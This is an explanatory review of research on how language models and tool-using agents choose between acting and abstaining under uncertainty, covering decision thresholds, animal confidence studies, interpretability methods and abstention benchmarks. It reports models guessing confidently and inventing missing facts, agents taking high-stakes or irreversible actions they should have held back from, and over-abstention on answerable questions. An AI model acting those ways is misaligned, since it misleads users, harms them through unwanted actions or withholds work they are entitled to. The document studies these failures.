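# Internal features that govern whether an AI agent acts or abstains under uncertainty

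## The choice between acting and abstaining, and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and adds one of the likely ones to the text. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which means some of its output goes to other software that runs a search, sends an email or charges a card. Both regularly have to respond when relevant facts are uncertain. A model facing a question can give its best guess or write that it does not know. An agent partway through a task can take the next step or hold back, perhaps to ask the user first.

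*Abstention* means withholding an answer or an action because of uncertainty, whether by saying so, asking a question or declining to proceed. In a *safety refusal*, by contrast, a model declines a request because the request is harmful. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained models, want to know whether the choice between acting and abstaining corresponds to something inside the model that they can find, read before the agent acts, and perhaps change. Most of the direct evidence comes from models answering questions, where researchers can easily count mistakes. They have done much less of this work on agents.

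Suppose a user who has booked a room for a festival weekend asks an AI assistant to move her to a hotel nearer the stage. The assistant has one tool that cancels reservations and another that searches for rooms. Cancelling first works if the second hotel has a room, but if the town is full, she may have nowhere to stay, because somebody else may have taken her original room by then. Searching first takes a few seconds. Benchmarks of tool-using agents measure how often agents make this kind of mistake.

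Suppose a researcher records the model's internal numbers over many such requests and finds a pattern that is strong just before the assistant cancels and weak when it searches first. The pattern could represent at least four different things. It could be *evidence* that the plan is right, such as a remark by the user that the second hotel had rooms yesterday. It could be the model's *confidence*, which is a single estimate, based on the evidence, of how likely the cancellation is to turn out well. It could be the *threshold* that confidence has to pass before the assistant acts. Or it could be the coming *action* itself. The model must represent "cancel" somehow to write the cancel command, and that representation would predict the cancellation almost perfectly while carrying no information about the model's confidence.

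Confidence and the threshold for acting can change independently. If the first hotel promises to reinstate any cancelled room within the hour, the assistant's confidence that the second hotel has a room should stay the same, because the evidence about that hotel hasn't changed. But the threshold should drop, so the assistant may now cancel at a level of confidence that was previously too low. If a search turns up three free rooms, confidence rises while the threshold stays the same. And if the user has written "never cancel anything without asking me", no level of confidence should lead the assistant to cancel without asking, so an inspector who reads a confidence of 0.99 from the model learns little about what the agent will do.

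### How much confidence an action needs

Decision theory supplies the threshold for an ideal chooser. Let *p* be the probability that acting turns out right, *g* the gain if it does, *l* the loss if it does not, and *a* the value of abstaining. On average, acting is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. It beats abstaining when that amount exceeds *a*, and rearranging the inequality gives the rule: act if

*p* > (*l* + *a*) / (*g* + *l*)

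In these examples, *g* is 1 and *a* is 0. If a wrong answer to a quiz question loses four times as much as a right one gains, *l* is 4 and the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. For an irreversible booking cancellation, *l* might be 19, which puts the threshold at 19/20, or 0.95. A model with a confidence of 0.90 in both cases should answer the question but not cancel the booking.

The value of abstaining, *a*, is easier to overlook. Writing "I don't know" in a quiz scores zero, so *a* = 0. An agent that holds back can usually search or ask, then finish the job a little later. If that is worth 0.8 of the full gain, the threshold for *l* = 4 rises from 0.80 to 0.96. Waiting can also do harm, such as when a discounted rate is about to expire. If *a* = −1, the threshold for the same loss falls to 0.60. Whether a high rate of abstention is right therefore depends on the setting. *Over-abstention* means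 abstaining where the model could have answered or acted correctly. *Calibrated abstention* means abstaining when, and only when, the chance of error is too high for the stakes.

The rule assumes that *p* is accurate and that the gain, the loss and the value of waiting have been quantified. It also applies to one choice at a time, so a threshold that looks strict for a single step may be too lax for a whole task. For example, an agent that takes 20 steps, each with an independent 0.95 chance of being right, completes all of them without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

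### Opt-out and waiting experiments in animals

The idea that a chooser first forms a level of confidence and then compares it with a threshold comes from psychology and neuroscience. Testing this in animals was difficult because they cannot report that they are unsure. People can report some of their memories and not others, and Hampton (2001) noted in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* that researchers had struggled to document this difference in animals. One way around the problem is to offer the animal a small, certain reward for skipping a test and a larger reward for answering it correctly.

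Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, showed two rhesus monkeys moving dots and rewarded them for looking toward a target on the side to which most of the dots were drifting. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared after the dots had gone. Choosing it always earned a drink about 80% as large as the one for a correct answer. An error earned nothing and brought a short time-out. In the formula, *g* is 1, *a* is about 0.8 and *l* is close to zero, so a monkey that maximised its reward would take the sure drink whenever its chance of being right fell below roughly 0.8.

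The monkeys took the guaranteed drink more often when the motion was weak or brief. They were also more accurate when they declined that drink than when it wasn't offered. This was true at almost every level of difficulty, and even when the experimenters replayed identical dots. A habit of skipping hard-looking displays would explain the first result but not the second, so the choice must have drawn on something that varied inside the animal from trial to trial.

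Kiani and Shadlen also recorded 70 neurons in a part of the parietal cortex where firing builds up in favour of one direction or the other. When firing was intermediate before the sure target appeared, the monkey was more likely to choose that target. A model with three adjustable parameters reproduced the behaviour. It accumulates evidence, converts the total and the elapsed time into a probability of being correct, and opts out if that probability is below a criterion. After the researchers fitted it to the other trials, it predicted accuracy on trials where the monkey declined the sure target, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match).

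Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) describe a weakness of opt-out tasks in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*. An animal may also prefer the safe option because its attention or motivation has lapsed, and since each trial yields either an answer or an opt-out, the experimenter cannot compare the two on the same trial. They trained rats to judge which of two odours dominated a mixture, report the answer by going to the left or right port, and wait there for water, which came after an unpredictable delay if the choice was correct. The rat could leave at any time and start again, so they used how long it waited as a measure of its confidence in the choice.

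The best waiting time follows from the same kind of reasoning as the threshold above. A rat should stay until the rate at which it can expect water falls below *k*, the average rate of reward it could earn by moving on. With *C* for confidence and *τ* for the time constant of the delays, Lak and colleagues derive

waiting time = *τ* ln[ *C*/(1 − *C*) × (1 − *kτ*)/(*kτ*) ]

In the experiment *τ* was 1.5 seconds. If *kτ* were 0.2, a rat with a confidence of 0.9 should wait about 5.4 seconds, and one with a confidence of 0.6 about 2.7. The rats' waits fitted the model well. Part of the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, mattered for acting on confidence but was not needed for choosing a port. When the researchers silenced it with a drug in four of the rats, those rats chose the correct port as often as before and waited as long on average, but their waits predicted less well whether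 they had been right.

That result suggests that choosing and reporting confidence are at least partly separate processes. The parietal recordings suggest otherwise, because the neurons that tracked the choice also tracked certainty. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) also find that parietal neurons supporting a choice carry information about whether it is correct, shortly before the animal responds. Lak and colleagues suspect that the brain computes choice and confidence together, then passes confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex. Behaviour alone would not have revealed any of this, and Kepecs and Mainen (2012) argue more generally in *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals* that behavioural reports offer a limited view of mechanism, so researchers must also measure internal representations.

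*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-stage account to language models answering multiple-choice questions. It uses the account to describe function and leaves open how a network implements it. The analogy is limited because a thirsty monkey has a real stake in the outcome, whereas any gains and losses that shape a model's choices come from its training and instructions. The animal work provides a hypothesis and some experimental designs for studying models, but it isn't evidence that models work the same way.

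### Reading a model's activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called *activations*. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, called the *residual stream*, that passes up the stack. The activations for one token at one layer are a few thousand numbers, which form a point, or vector, in a space with that many dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a particular combination of the numbers along which some property varies. If activations shift steadily in one direction as a model becomes more likely to abstain, that direction is a candidate for abstention. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal).

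The simplest recipe for finding a direction is the *difference in means*. The researcher collects activations from cases where the property is high and cases where it is low, averages each group, and subtracts:

**v** = mean(activations, high group) − mean(activations, low group)

Kumaran and colleagues built a confidence vector from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so that the groups would differ in confidence but not in accuracy. However, the vector also captures any other average difference between the groups. They had ranked the questions by the model's probability for its best answer minus its probability for abstaining. In the high-confidence group, the model therefore gave more probability to an answer (0.64 against 0.29 on average) and less to abstaining (0.12 against 0.27). The vector may mix confidence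 with the model's upcoming choice to answer or abstain.

A *linear probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, for instance whether the agent is about to cancel. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and bases its prediction on the total. The researcher fits the weights on some cases and tests them on others. Because the probe is so simple, good predictions show that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might predict cancellations by detecting the word "urgent" in the user's message, even though the cancellations depend on something else.

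Difference in means and probes require the researcher to choose a property beforehand, but a *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many at once. Each component, or *feature*, has its own direction and is active on few inputs, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it. The method can reveal features nobody thought to look for, but the dictionary depends on the settings and the training text, the reconstruction is imperfect, and each feature's label is a person's or another model's interpretation of examples.

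Some measures assess how good a signal is rather than where it sits. The usual score for a probe or a confidence estimate is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The researcher decides what counts as positive, and a signal can do well under one definition and poorly under another. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, scores the same confidence values twice, once for how well they separate right answers from wrong ones and once for how well they separate answers the model later stands by from those it withdraws.

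*Calibration*, unlike AUROC, measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.8 are right. The expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. A model that assigned 0.6 to every answer and was right 60% of the time would have a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, since its confidence would not separate right answers from wrong ones. The threshold formula needs confidence scores that both rank right answers above wrong ones and match the model's actual accuracy.

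Researchers get those confidence numbers in two ways. *Log-probability confidence* comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its answer options. These are often too extreme, so researchers divide the model's raw scores by a constant called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. They choose the temperature that minimises calibration error on a separate set of questions. *Verbal confidence* is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

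### Changing the activations

Probes and feature dictionaries leave the model as it was. To learn whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers have to intervene. *Steering* adds the direction to the activations while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + *α***v**

The number *α* sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses its direction. Kumaran and colleagues scaled their vector to 3% of the typical size of the residual stream, then multiplied it by values between 0.5 and 2. *Ablation* instead removes the direction from the activations by subtracting their component along it, which leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. With a sparse autoencoder, ablation means setting one feature to zero.

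If steering a model toward "confident" makes it abstain less, the direction has a causal effect on abstention, which a probe can't establish. But a hard enough push in almost any direction disturbs a network, so a convincing experiment also tries random vectors of the same length, and checks that the model still writes sensibly and still correctly answers the questions it got right before. If ablating the direction changes the model's behaviour, that is good evidence that the model relies on it in ordinary use, though seeing no change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the network may carry the same information elsewhere.

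Even a clean intervention only partly resolves the fourfold ambiguity in the hotel example. A vector that makes the assistant cancel more often may have raised its confidence that a room exists, lowered its threshold for cancelling, or written "cancel" fairly directly into the output. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to measure confidence while steering and vary the stakes independently. If confidence in the second hotel stays flat while cancellations rise, the vector is unlikely to be working by raising confidence. If the assistant also cancels just as readily when the first room is irreplaceable as when the hotel would give it back, the vector has probably bypassed the weighing of risk.

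## How well models recognise the limits of their knowledge

Judging whether a model abstains at the right times requires knowing which questions it can answer. A model's *knowledge boundary* is the line between the questions it answers reliably and those it doesn't. The evidence on this boundary comes from question answering rather than from agents.

### Measuring the boundary

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the model draws tokens in proportion to its computed probabilities. To measure how reliably a model knows something, researchers ask the same question many times and calculate the share of correct answers. They label the question "known" if that share exceeds a chosen threshold.

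Whether a question is labelled "known" depends on how many times the model is asked and what share of its answers must be right. Suppose a model gives the right year 30% of the time when asked when a minor bridge opened. A researcher who asks once has a 30% chance of labelling the question known. One who asks 30 times will almost never label it known if more than half the answers must be right, but has a 72% chance of doing so if only a quarter must be. The table shows the chance of a "known" label under five rules, assuming the answers are independent.

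| Rule for the label "known" | Model is right 10% of the time | Right 30% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in a single run | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Right in more than half of 10 runs | under 1% | 5% | 63% |
| Right in more than half of 30 runs | under 1% | under 1% | 82% |
| Right in more than a quarter of 30 runs | under 1% | 72% | over 99% |
| Right in at least one of 30 runs | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

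More runs make the label more stable, but the researcher still has to choose the pass mark. The right choice depends on the stakes, as does the threshold for acting.

Studies use very different rules for deciding whether a model knows an answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, took 30 samples per question and usually set the pass mark at 50% correct. For a set of maths word problems they sometimes lowered it to 25%, because the model got few of the problems right more than half the time. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) is much more lenient. It varies the wording of each question across 30 paraphrases, along with the instructions and the sampling settings, and counts the knowledge as accessible if any variant gets a right answer without extra hints. Under a rule like that, a lucky guess can be counted as knowledge.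 Even a 50% pass mark doesn't always prevent this. Kadavath and colleagues mention the request to name a composite number between 1 and 100, which a model could get right about three times in four by picking at random.

When there is no answer key, researchers can measure how much the answers vary. If *p*ⱼ is the share of runs that gave answer *j*, the *entropy* of the answers is

*u* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

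Entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, a split of six and four gives 0.67, and ten different answers give 2.30. *KA2L* (2026) sorts questions by entropy over ten samples and finds a middle band, from about 1.3 to 1.7, in which the answers mix correct facts with plausible inventions. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different scale, on which questions with an entropy of 40 or less count as inside the boundary, those at 170 or more count as outside, and the many values in between count as neither. Both approaches seem more accurate than a single cut-off, since many questions do fall in between. But a model that gives the same wrong date ten times out of ten has an entropy of 0, so it looks as though it knows the answer.

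### Training a model to predict whether it knows

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied whether a language model can estimate its own reliability. They worked mainly with models trained only to predict text, which had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The researchers first had each model answer a question and then judge whether its answer was true or false, recording the probability it gave to "true". Answers that the largest model rated above 0.5 were correct far more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before it judged one of them improved the results on short-answer tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5.

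An agent would need its estimate before it acts, and the team's other experiment is closer to that situation. The researchers trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether their answers would be correct. The models made this prediction through an extra output that the researchers added. If 20 of a model's 30 sampled answers to a trivia question were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and ten labelled "I don't know", so the model learned the proportion. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model, counting a question as known if more than half the sampled answers were right.

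| Test questions | After training on trivia only | After training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia helped with every other task, though only slightly with story completion and word problems. Larger models generalised better than smaller ones. The models' probabilities transferred less well than their ranking of questions. The models were well calibrated on trivia but mostly underconfident on other tasks. In arithmetic, the trivia-trained model had an AUROC of 0.928 and a Brier score of 0.194. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so a model that always predicted 0.5 would get 0.25. Including arithmetic in the training cut the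 Brier score to 0.042. The trivia-trained model's probabilities therefore separated easy sums from hard ones but were too inaccurate to compare with a threshold.

A model could predict its own successes well by learning which questions are hard for everybody, so accurate prediction isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so general difficulty may still account for much of the result. However, a model's estimated chance of success also depended on the information it was given, rising when the prompt included either a document containing the answer or a useful hint for a maths problem.

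The experiment also provides limited evidence about ordinary behaviour. The researchers adjusted the whole model while training the extra output. Their result shows that a model can learn to produce this estimate, but the original model may not have computed it, or may have computed it without using it to choose what to write.

A simpler test in the same paper suggests that models have a separate difficulty using such an estimate. The team replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and even the largest model picked the new option too rarely. Giving the models twenty worked examples didn't fix the problem.

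### Training a model to say it is unsure

Later researchers tried to change what models say when they reach the limits of their knowledge. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued that the usual method of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) teaches a model to guess, because it trains the model to answer every question, including those whose answers it never learned. They called their alternative "refusal-aware", although it concerns abstaining out of uncertainty, not refusing for safety reasons.

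The researchers first have the original model answer every training question once, and sort the questions by whether it was right. They then fine-tune the model on each training question with its correct answer, followed by a question about whether it is sure. The reply in the training text is "I am sure" for questions the model originally got right and "I am unsure" for the rest. The fine-tuned model gives an answer and a statement of certainty, and the researchers combine the probabilities of both into a confidence score.

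The researchers tested R-Tuning on models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using simple factual questions from ParaRel and multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU. The main score was average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the accuracy at successive cut-offs. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in ten of twelve comparisons. On ParaRel questions from the same domains as the training data, the gain was under half a point out of 100 for every model. The 13-billion-parameter model gained the most, scoring 77.30 with R-Tuning against 64.12 with ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar ParaRel domains, and 68.87 against 51.93 on familiar MMLU domains. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse with R-Tuning on unfamiliar ParaRel domains, scoring 74.61 against 78.08.

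Zhang and colleagues conclude that R-Tuning scales well, because its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning grows with model size. However, part of that growth comes from ordinary fine-tuning doing worse on the larger model. On unfamiliar ParaRel domains, its score dropped from 78.08 with the 7-billion-parameter model to 64.12 with the 13-billion-parameter one, while R-Tuning's score rose by less than three points.

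Labelling the training data from a single run is also noisy, because a question that a model gets right 60% of the time has a 40% chance of being labelled "unsure". In a variant, Zhang and colleagues asked each question ten times, computed the entropy of the answers, and labelled the most uncertain half "unsure". This generally improved average precision further. But it labels half the questions "unsure" no matter how many the model can answer. If a model could reliably answer 90% of them, at least four-fifths of the "unsure" labels would go to questions it can answer, and it might learn to abstain far too often.

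Average precision would barely reflect that problem, because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) defines two measures that would reflect it. The abstention rate is the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would score 100% on both.

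Researchers still use and refine this kind of training. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) compares its own method with plain "I don't know" fine-tuning by asking a 7-billion-parameter model each trivia question ten times. With the newer method, the model responded properly over 70% of the time on more questions, both those it should answer and those it should decline. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that look up documents before answering. What such a model can answer changes with every document it retrieves, so a refusal that was right before the search can be wrong after it. Deciding whether an agent needs a tool similarly requires comparing what the model can do with the tool and without it.

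### Why guessing can pay

R-Tuning attributes guessing to the examples a model learns from. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, also considers how developers grade the model. It gives one explanation for how *hallucinations* (plausible but false statements) arise and another for why they persist.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces hallucinations to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It compares writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the sorting by accepting statements to which it assigns a high enough probability, and the paper proves that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of sorting errors. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model has little chance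 of correctly sorting those it hasn't seen. The paper therefore estimates that the share of such facts a model gets wrong will be at least the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a newly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that a model can decline to answer, so later training could in principle remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages declining. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. They checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining.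 The tenth gives some, though its grading scale may still put "I don't know" below an answer that contains errors.

They propose stating a threshold *t* in the instructions to each question, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* > *t*. It is the decision rule for an ideal chooser again, with a gain of 1, nothing for abstaining and a loss of *t*/(1 − *t*). For thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle one, which is a slip.)

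Other benchmarks subtract points for errors without telling the model how many. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) penalises wrong guesses relative to abstaining, on an index from −100 to 100. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, it covers 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and a score of zero means a model gave as many right answers as wrong ones. The implied penalty is one point, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold may suit trivia but would be reckless for many actions. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the penalty so that a model can adapt to it. Otherwise, a model that suits one threshold will be too cautious or too bold for another.

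### Testing the argument

The argument does explain some awkward published scores. A later version of it, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The o4-mini model answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a developer choosing on accuracy alone would pick o4-mini.

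In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. They added a scoring rule to every SimpleQA question, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, so some of their guessing depends on what they are told about the stakes. The team also tried having each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this cut errors but lowered accuracy, which would give a developer a reason to reject it. Under the added scoring rules, with a small change for the threshold of zero, it raised every model's score at every penalty.

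However, stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the precaution, so they would have done better by never answering. These scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers each model chose to give were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

That result doesn't refute the argument, which is about training and selection. If developers have favoured models that guess for years, one added sentence may not stop a model from guessing. But the experiment compares scoring rules for finished models, so it can't show that different grading during training would have produced a different model. Kalai and colleagues read the negative scores as overconfidence, but it is just as possible that the models estimated their chances of being right fairly well and didn't raise their thresholds for answering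 far enough.

Exam-style grading may not fully explain why models guess. The models that Kadavath and colleagues found to be biased against "none of the above" were pure language models, so rewards for exam-style guessing in later training can't have caused that bias. This evidence is indirect, because choosing "none of the above" means claiming that the other options are wrong, which saying "I don't know" does not. The formal argument also covers only questions that have a right answer and on which every abstention scores zero. Many real requests have no right answer as they stand, and a sensible grader would count abstaining on them as correct.

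### Questions with no good answer

AbstentionBench consists largely of requests like that. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, alongside answerable ones on which a model should not abstain. They group the questions into six types:

- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions that rest on a false premise
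- questions about events too recent for the model's training data
- subjective questions, where the answer depends on personal views
- questions whose context leaves out a necessary fact
- questions where it is unclear what the user wants

In one of the paper's examples, a user's dog has been prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the user asks how much to give without saying what the dog weighs. A useful response would be to ask for the weight. To create more cases with missing information, the team took maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

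The team tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama, and used a small Llama model to decide whether each response was an abstention. Its labels matched those of human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models don't mean much. The main score was recall, the abstention rate defined above. Because recall doesn't measure over-abstention, the team also computed precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found it generally high.

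Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set with missing details. The models had trouble with every type of question except those that nobody can answer. Size made almost no difference among Llama models of 8 to 405 billion parameters. More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining. They abstained better on maths problems with missing facts, but worse on questions about recent events.

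Kirichenko and colleagues compared two *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a long chain of working before they answer, with the models they were built from. One was a Llama model with further training based on DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, built on Qwen 2.5. Surprisingly, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where the same training improved accuracy. When a problem lacked a necessary fact, the reasoning models often invented one and solved the completed problem. Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one maths dataset and got worse on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

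Kirichenko and colleagues tested the open Tülu 3 models after each stage of training to see where abstention got worse. Abstention mostly improved while the models learned from example answers and then from human preferences between answers. It declined in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. This decline is some of the best support for Kalai and colleagues, since it directly followed a reward for being right. But for questions with a missing fact, abstention dropped sharply in the first stage, before any such reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example answers included too few questions of that type, which is closer to Zhang and colleagues' explanation for guessing.

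An instruction describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision, so the models could evidently abstain more often than they did without it. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the instruction fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so its figures may not describe current systems. Newer models differed widely on *VB* (2026), a smaller test with 300 questions about what is visible in an image and partial credit for abstaining. GPT-5 abstained 78 times, Claude Opus 4.5 18 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 times. Abstaining more often doesn't mean that a model abstains at the right times. GPT-5 scored 0.625 overall, lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.727. The newest models had no clear advantage on this test over the older GPT-4o, which scored 0.728.

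### What a wrong answer leaves open

Three hypothetical models each answer a question that they get right 40% of the time, with a stated penalty of 3 points for an error. All three should abstain, since the threshold for answering is 0.75. The first has a confidence of 0.9, so it is right to answer by its own estimate. The second has an accurate confidence of 0.4 but applies a threshold of 0.3. The third also has a confidence of 0.4 and represents the threshold correctly, but neither affects what it writes, perhaps because its training strongly favours giving an answer.

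These models can't be told apart by their three wrong answers alone, yet each needs a different repair. More accurate confidence would help the first model but not the third. Varying the penalty gives more information, but an answer still shows only that confidence was above the threshold. A model with high confidence and a high threshold can make the same choices as a model with low confidence and a low threshold. To tell them apart, researchers need a measure of confidence that doesn't come from the choice itself, such as the one Kumaran and colleagues used when they estimated GPT-4o's threshold.

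The first case also covers both a model that lacks the fact without noticing and one that has the fact but fails to retrieve it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* distinguishes wrong answers to questions that the model gets right in some other wording from wrong answers to questions it never gets right. For the first group, abstaining avoids the error but loses a correct answer that rephrasing the question might have produced. Features that respond to names a model knows could help explain these errors, if they are active even when the model answers wrongly.

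Some evidence from reasoning models supports the third case. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models expressed more uncertainty in their written working than in their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but often fail to act on it. Written doubts are weak evidence by themselves, because s1.1 was trained to interrupt itself with "Wait" and criticise its own steps, and may do so whether or not anything is wrong. Activations that distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems, even when the model went on to answer both, would be better evidence that it had the information and didn't use it.

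## How often agents act when they should hold back

An agent must decide whether to act or abstain before every tool call, not just once like a model answering a quiz question. Going ahead can be right at the first step and wrong by the fifth. Often the reason to stop isn't in the request. For example, an agent asked to clean up a folder may discover only on opening it that some files are tagged "do not delete". Timing matters too, because an agent can take actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, while a wrong quiz answer changes nothing outside the quiz. If the agent recognises its mistake even one step late, an apology may not help the user.

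### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as a mailbox or an airline booking system. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task changes one thing in the instruction, the data or the tools, so that the agent should refuse or ask a question. For example, one user asks for the boarding pass email for a particular booking number. In the paired task, the number is missing and the inbox contains several boarding passes.

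In about half the pairs, the user asks the agent to change something, and two checks decide whether the agent passes. A program searches the log of tool calls for the critical one, such as the call that sends the email. The language model GPT-5.4 reads only the agent's final message and judges whether the agent abstained. To pass the should-abstain task, the agent must not make the critical call, and it must also refuse, ask a question or point out the problem. An agent that silently stops fails because the user learns nothing from it, and an agent that acts and then expresses doubts also fails. In the remaining pairs, the user asks only for a report, so there is no critical call and GPT-5.4's judgment alone decides the result.

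The main score, *paired accuracy*, is the share of pairs on which an agent passes both the should-act task and the should-abstain task. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails one task in every pair, so it scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *q* passes both tasks with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%.

The pairs cover eight reasons for holding back. The table shows paired accuracy for each reason, as a percentage, averaged over all 17 models and for the two that scored highest overall.

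| Reason to hold back | When it appears | Example | All models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Before any tool call | "Send the patient's record", with no patient named | 51 | 69 | 55 |
| Ambiguous instruction | Before | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive or delete | 39 | 33 | 50 |
| Contradictory instruction | Before | Find a nonstop flight with at least one stop | 33 | 64 | 69 |
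| High stakes | Before | Post the user's salary to a company channel | 36 | 53 | 48 |
| Missing tool | Before | Send a Slack message using only email tools | 67 | 97 | 80 |
| Broken tool | During the task | A necessary search returns an error every time | 56 | 49 | 66 |
| Conflicting evidence | During | The user says 2 pm and the calendar says 3 pm | 28 | 37 | 40 |
| Emerging risk | During | Files due for deletion carry a "do not delete" tag | 55 | 74 | 67 |

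Not all of these cases involve uncertainty in the strict sense. An agent without a Slack tool can be certain that it can't send the message, and one that leaves a tagged file alone is following a rule. A single internal signal for "unsure" might therefore explain only some rows of the table.

### What the scores show

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy, at 59.5%, statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Thirteen of the 17 models scored below 50%, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should abstain. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. It made little difference whether the reason to stop appeared before or during the task, but models did far better when tools were missing than when two sources disagreed.

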